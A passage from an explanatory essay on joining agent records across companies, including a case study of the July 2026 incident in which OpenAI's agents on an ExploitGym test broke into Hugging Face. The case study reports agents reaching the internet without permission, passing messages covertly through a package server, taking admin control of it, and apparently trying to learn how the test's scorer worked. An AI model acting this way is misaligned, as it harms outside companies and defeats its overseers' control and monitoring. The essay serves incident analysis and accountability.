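The last condition is the easiest to meet. A payment message contains mainly an amount, a currency, dates and the parties' details, while an agent may hand over a long conversation, several photos and a vague request. The firms can include only a hash of that material in the shared record. But the UETR gives banks one number for the whole chain, whereas firms that sign receipts only with their direct partners have to follow the work from receipt to receipt. If Firm B asked a repair shop for a quote and the two exchanged no receipt, the chain of receipts would end at Firm B.

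A platform could supply the other two conditions. An online marketplace or freight exchange can refuse a message without a valid receipt, much as Swift can refuse a payment message without a UETR. Outside such platforms, a large customer can demand receipts from its suppliers. The technical standards don't compel anyone. Even the agreed format for trace context in MCP messages is optional.

Joining records is hardest for companies whose agents deal with strangers. Reid and colleagues call these settings open environments and conclude that no party there has the standing to issue identities to everyone. An agent that behaves badly can return under another name. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents. Agent platforms can issue identities to their own agents, but people who run an agent on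 their own computer have no comparable issuer.

The technical parts exist, and Reid and colleagues cite Let's Encrypt as a precedent. It issues free, automated certificates to websites and made encrypted connections nearly universal. No similar issuer exists for agents, and nobody has offered to fund one.

Suppose a customer's personal agent files a claim with Firm B, which has never dealt with that agent before. The agent can sign a receipt with a key it has just created. If the agent returns with the same key, Firm B knows that it is dealing with the same key holder, but not who that is. To link the agent to a person, Firm B has to rely on details it can check itself, such as the delivery number and the bank account for the settlement.

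### Why firms refuse to share

Even firms with a contract and working software may prefer not to share their records. Liability is probably the strongest reason. Firm A's ticket contains the sentence "Warehouse confirms damage before loading", which would probably defeat its claim. Firm A therefore benefits from keeping the records separate, while Firm B would benefit from joining them. In another dispute, their interests could be reversed.

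The law doesn't always remove this incentive. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop with 30 experts from research, industry and government. They note that EU law assigns duties by role, such as provider or deployer of an AI system, and that these roles don't fit neatly onto a workflow spread over several companies. Firm A may fulfil its own record-keeping duties while Firm B controls the log that an investigator needs. Jenkins and colleagues call for research into models of shared responsibility that would identify what evidence is needed to judge each party's part in an incident and when a duty should pass from one party to another.

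Trade secrets are easier to protect. Firm B's log might reveal that its adjusters always start with an offer of 60%, which Firm A would want to know. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each log entry has its own encryption key, so Firm B could open three entries out of a thousand and keep the others closed. This works only if Firm B can choose what to disclose. The software derives the keys for a group of entries from a single key, and if a court made Firm B hand that key over, every entry in the group would be readable. Companies can sometimes avoid sharing raw records. Reid and colleagues mention a 2025 trial in which Swift and 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data.

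Personal data creates a more basic conflict, because a log that explains more of what happened usually contains more about the people involved. Firm A's claim includes photos of a customer's home, and its log names the clerk and the supervisor. Jenkins and colleagues propose dividing records into layers that different people can access, and storing evidence longer than routine data. They regard the balance between accountability and privacy as a value judgement that technology can't settle.

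Hashing personal data doesn't necessarily hide it. The past 110 years contain about 40,000 possible dates of birth, and a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second. Someone who sees the hash of a date of birth can therefore find the date. Firm A should add a long random number before hashing and share that number only with people allowed to check the entry.

The computing requirements are small. *Agent Flight Recorder* needs 512 bytes for the basic record of an entry, or about 51 megabytes for 100,000 entries, not counting the encrypted contents. The human work is probably the larger burden. People have to replace stolen keys, agree on definitions, answer requests and decide which entries to disclose. Firms with software from different vendors may also have identity systems that don't work together. According to Reid and colleagues, no institution is yet clearly responsible for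 connecting them.

These objections are easiest to overcome before anything has gone wrong. When Firm A and Firm B negotiate their contract, neither knows whose records will be embarrassing, so both may accept a rule that treats them equally. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend that all participants agree on a joint response to data leaks before any incident. The contract could specify who may request which entries, how long both firms keep them and what happens if one is missing. For example, if Firm B signed a receipt but can't produce the matching log entry, the contract could require it to accept Firm A's version of the handoff unless it has other evidence. It would then usually be in Firm B's interest to keep even unflattering records.

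## How the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was traced to OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well they can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had not intended them to attack anyone. The two companies did not discover whose agents were responsible until a week after the intrusion ended. No trace identifier connected the companies' records, so people had to link the records afterwards.

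### What each company knew, and when

The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's 26 August technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, lists the late-July publications.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 13 July | Agents enter its production systems on 11 July. It detects the intrusion in the week beginning 13 July | Its agents are running the test, but it doesn't know that they have reached Hugging Face |
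| 16 July | It discloses the intrusion and says it doesn't know which model drove the attack | It learns of the intrusion from the disclosure |
| 17 July | It receives OpenAI's question | As a customer, it asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 July | | An alert reports unusual activity inside its own systems. It sees no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | It compares findings with OpenAI | It concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
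| 21 July | | It says publicly that its models were involved |
| 27 and 28 July | It publishes a technical timeline on the 27th | It adds details to its statement on the 28th |
| 26 August | | It publishes its technical report. Outside investigators publish theirs on the same day |

Until 20 July, Hugging Face had a detailed record of an attack by an unknown party, while OpenAI had its agents' records but didn't know what the agents had done at Hugging Face. The companies were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI asked about its own data and had no reason yet to ask about its agents.

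The alert of 19 July was partly luck. Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered it, and OpenAI says that activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the alert would not have gone off, and the companies might have needed much longer to find the connection.

### What Hugging Face rebuilt

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's timeline. The company recovered about 17,600 actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

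Most of the detail came from an external sandbox that belonged to neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI. The agents had worked from this computing environment, which a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while stopping the intrusion, and worked out which commands and test submissions the entries represented. It then matched these actions to its own platform logs, especially those from the machines that process datasets, the interface that outside programs use, and the part of its cloud system where the agents' commands ran.

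Hugging Face used a language model for much of this work. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran the openly available model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reported that the analysis took hours instead of days.

The summary gives no matching rule or error rate, but the conditions were better than in Firm A's search for the draft behind an approval. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks the total down by day:

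| Day | Reconstructed actions |
|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 |
| 10 July | 1,135 |
| 11 July | 7,677 |
| 12 July | 3,892 |
| 13 July | 1,130 |

Even on 11 July, the agents took only about five actions a minute on average. If the clocks on both sides agreed to within about ten seconds, one or two other actions would typically match the time of a given log entry, and the command text could often rule those out. Firm A had 114 wrong candidates for each approval and much less text to compare.

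Hugging Face's platform logs could not have replaced the sandbox logs. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained data from inside the production systems early on 11 July, so most of the roughly 4,900 actions of the first two days, 28% of the total, must have taken place elsewhere.

Hugging Face could reconstruct what the agents did from the commands in the recovered logs, but most of the evidence about their number and motives was at OpenAI. The summary describes the attacker as one agent and infers that it wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' recorded reasoning at OpenAI, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had taken part and that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automatic scorer worked.

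### What connected the two investigations

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders were examining files from an online account that the agents had used for storage. The account belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls "Organization 1". Among the files they found credentials, such as passwords and access keys, for Hugging Face. They contacted the company, and the two sides found three matches:

| Match | What OpenAI had | What Hugging Face had | How else it could have come about |
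|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | A record that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion | A different attacker took the same credentials |
| Storage account | The account at Organization 1 | The same account in its own investigation | A different attacker used the same account |
| Server name | An internal server that supplies software packages to its agents | That server's network name in its own investigation | Hard to explain unless the attack involved OpenAI's systems |

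Press accounts focus on how the two companies first made the connection. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* (Willison, 2026) is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. According to Willison, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, learned that it already had, and then realised that both companies were dealing with the same incident.

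OpenAI's report is more cautious, treating the replaced credentials as making a connection possible and the server name and storage account as further support. That seems right, because Hugging Face had also begun replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replaced credential wasn't necessarily a stolen one. The login for the storage account had leaked publicly before the agents found it, so somebody else could have used it. The server name is probably the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, since an outside attacker would have had little reason to involve one of OpenAI's internal servers.

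All three worked as correlation identifiers, although they were by-products of the attack. They survived because both companies preserved what they found. Signed joint logs would not have helped, because the agents weren't using a channel on which the companies exchanged receipts.

Hugging Face's 27 July timeline also attributes the attack to OpenAI's agents, but OpenAI contributed to that document, so the two later accounts are not independent. The 16 July disclosure is better evidence on the points it covers, because Hugging Face wrote it before either company knew of the connection.

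### Warnings that did not reach the responders

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, where agents exchanged information without permission. The team also saw agents reach the internet when they weren't supposed to.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
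- **5 July.** After an outage of the same server, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and removed the access that agents had been using. Security tests resumed on 7 July.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or why the agents' communication mattered. The observation from late May had not reached them in a usable form. Apparently the 27 June finding hadn't either, although it was eight days old and concerned the same server.

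As with Firm A's clerk and supervisor, the people who had to decide weren't told what others already knew. The July responders might have learned of the June finding through a shared incident number or by searching past incidents for the server's name. Knowing about it might not have changed their decision, because the June responders had known about the message board and still let the test continue. The July responders also needed an explanation of why communication between agents was dangerous.

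The public record of these handoffs is much less detailed than the record of the attack. OpenAI's list of key events gives the agents' actions to the minute but omits the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June. The report does not explain whom the May team told or whether the team wrote anything down. More may come out later. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and that other states have asked it to preserve internal documents.

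On 27 June the test continued because nobody decided to stop it. OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that, after the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI gave three outsiders access to some of its records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They published the terms:

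| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Time on site | Six days over three visits. The original plan was two days |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, as defined by OpenAI. Nearly all the data was from 7 July or later |
| Questions | Seven, agreed on 29 July. OpenAI asked for one of them |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries. The investigators could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
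| Interviews | Nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | None, though OpenAI provided free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it in their report. One removal they note concerns how OpenAI trained and used the internal research model behind most of the attack. They could not question that model themselves.

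The investigators had to infer links even inside one company. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them. They also traced messages on the board to the agents that had written them. After checking a random sample of 100 messages, they concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could see only a little over 90% of the activity. Some of the records were also unreliable.

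There was too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They still thought they could not have done the investigation in the time available without it.

Wijk and colleagues' remit did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the compromise extended, what happened before or after the agreed period, or how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. They therefore did not check the matches of 20 July or the handling of the earlier warnings. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but those advisers were working on OpenAI's behalf.

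Another gap is that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact prompt OpenAI gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues say only in general terms that each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness to solve its task.

### Which delays an identifier could have shortened

| Interval | Length | Could a shared identifier have shortened it? |
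|---|---|---|
| From the first internal observation in late May to the link on 20 July | About eight weeks | Mostly no. People had relevant information but didn't pass it on or act on it |
| From the first access to Hugging Face's production systems to its detection | Two to five days | No. Hugging Face first had to notice the intrusion |
| From detection to the link on 20 July | Four to seven days | Yes, if Hugging Face could have recognised the identifier as OpenAI's |
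| From the link to OpenAI's public statement | One day | No |
| From that statement to the full report | 36 days | Perhaps a little. Identifiers and times on every action would have saved some reconstruction |

An ordinary `traceparent` header would probably not have helped with the third interval, because Hugging Face could not have told from the header's random identifier which company to call. The agents' requests also passed through other organisations' systems, any of which could have dropped the header. An agent working around its restrictions also has no reason to keep its activity traceable.

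The companies could have gained more by comparing the identifiers they already had. Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July contained no server or account names. If Hugging Face had mentioned the server name when OpenAI got in touch the next day, OpenAI might have recognised its own server three days earlier. This assumes that Hugging Face had found the name by then, which is unclear from OpenAI's report. A company that has just been attacked also has good reasons not to give such details to every customer who asks.

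Earlier detection would have saved the most time. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so it may work less well on the next incident.

In a case involving an Australian Medicare portal, notification may have been a larger part of the delay. The portal was reportedly accessed on 18 June, OpenAI became aware in August, and the government was notified on 10 September. If these dates are right, OpenAI became aware 44 to 74 days after the access, and the government was notified 10 to 40 days later, for a total of 84 days. An identifier in the portal's logs might have shortened the first period, but only if someone at the portal had noticed the access and known whose identifier it was. It could not have shortened the second, because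 OpenAI already knew. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI informed the other company on the day it found the connection.

### Why intrusions are weak evidence about ordinary work

In some ways, the Hugging Face case makes reconstruction look harder than it usually is, because an intruder doesn't help its target trace it. Firm A and Firm B can agree in advance to exchange identifiers, such as claim numbers, and to use a common format for receipts. They also have no reason to make their software hard to trace.

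In other ways, the Hugging Face case makes reconstruction look easier. Both companies assigned security teams and hired outside specialists. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model time in six days, and Firm A won't spend nearly that much to explain a €4,800 refund. Most of the disputed work also took place in software that kept logs, and OpenAI had stored the agents' reasoning. But in the refund case, the most important fact came up in a six-minute phone call that nobody recorded.

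The case is known because the reconstruction succeeded. If an intrusion leaves no stolen credential or server name that two companies can compare, one company may record it as an attack by an unknown party, and the other may never learn that its agents were involved. Nobody can count such cases, so one success in July 2026 can't show how often two companies manage to connect their records.
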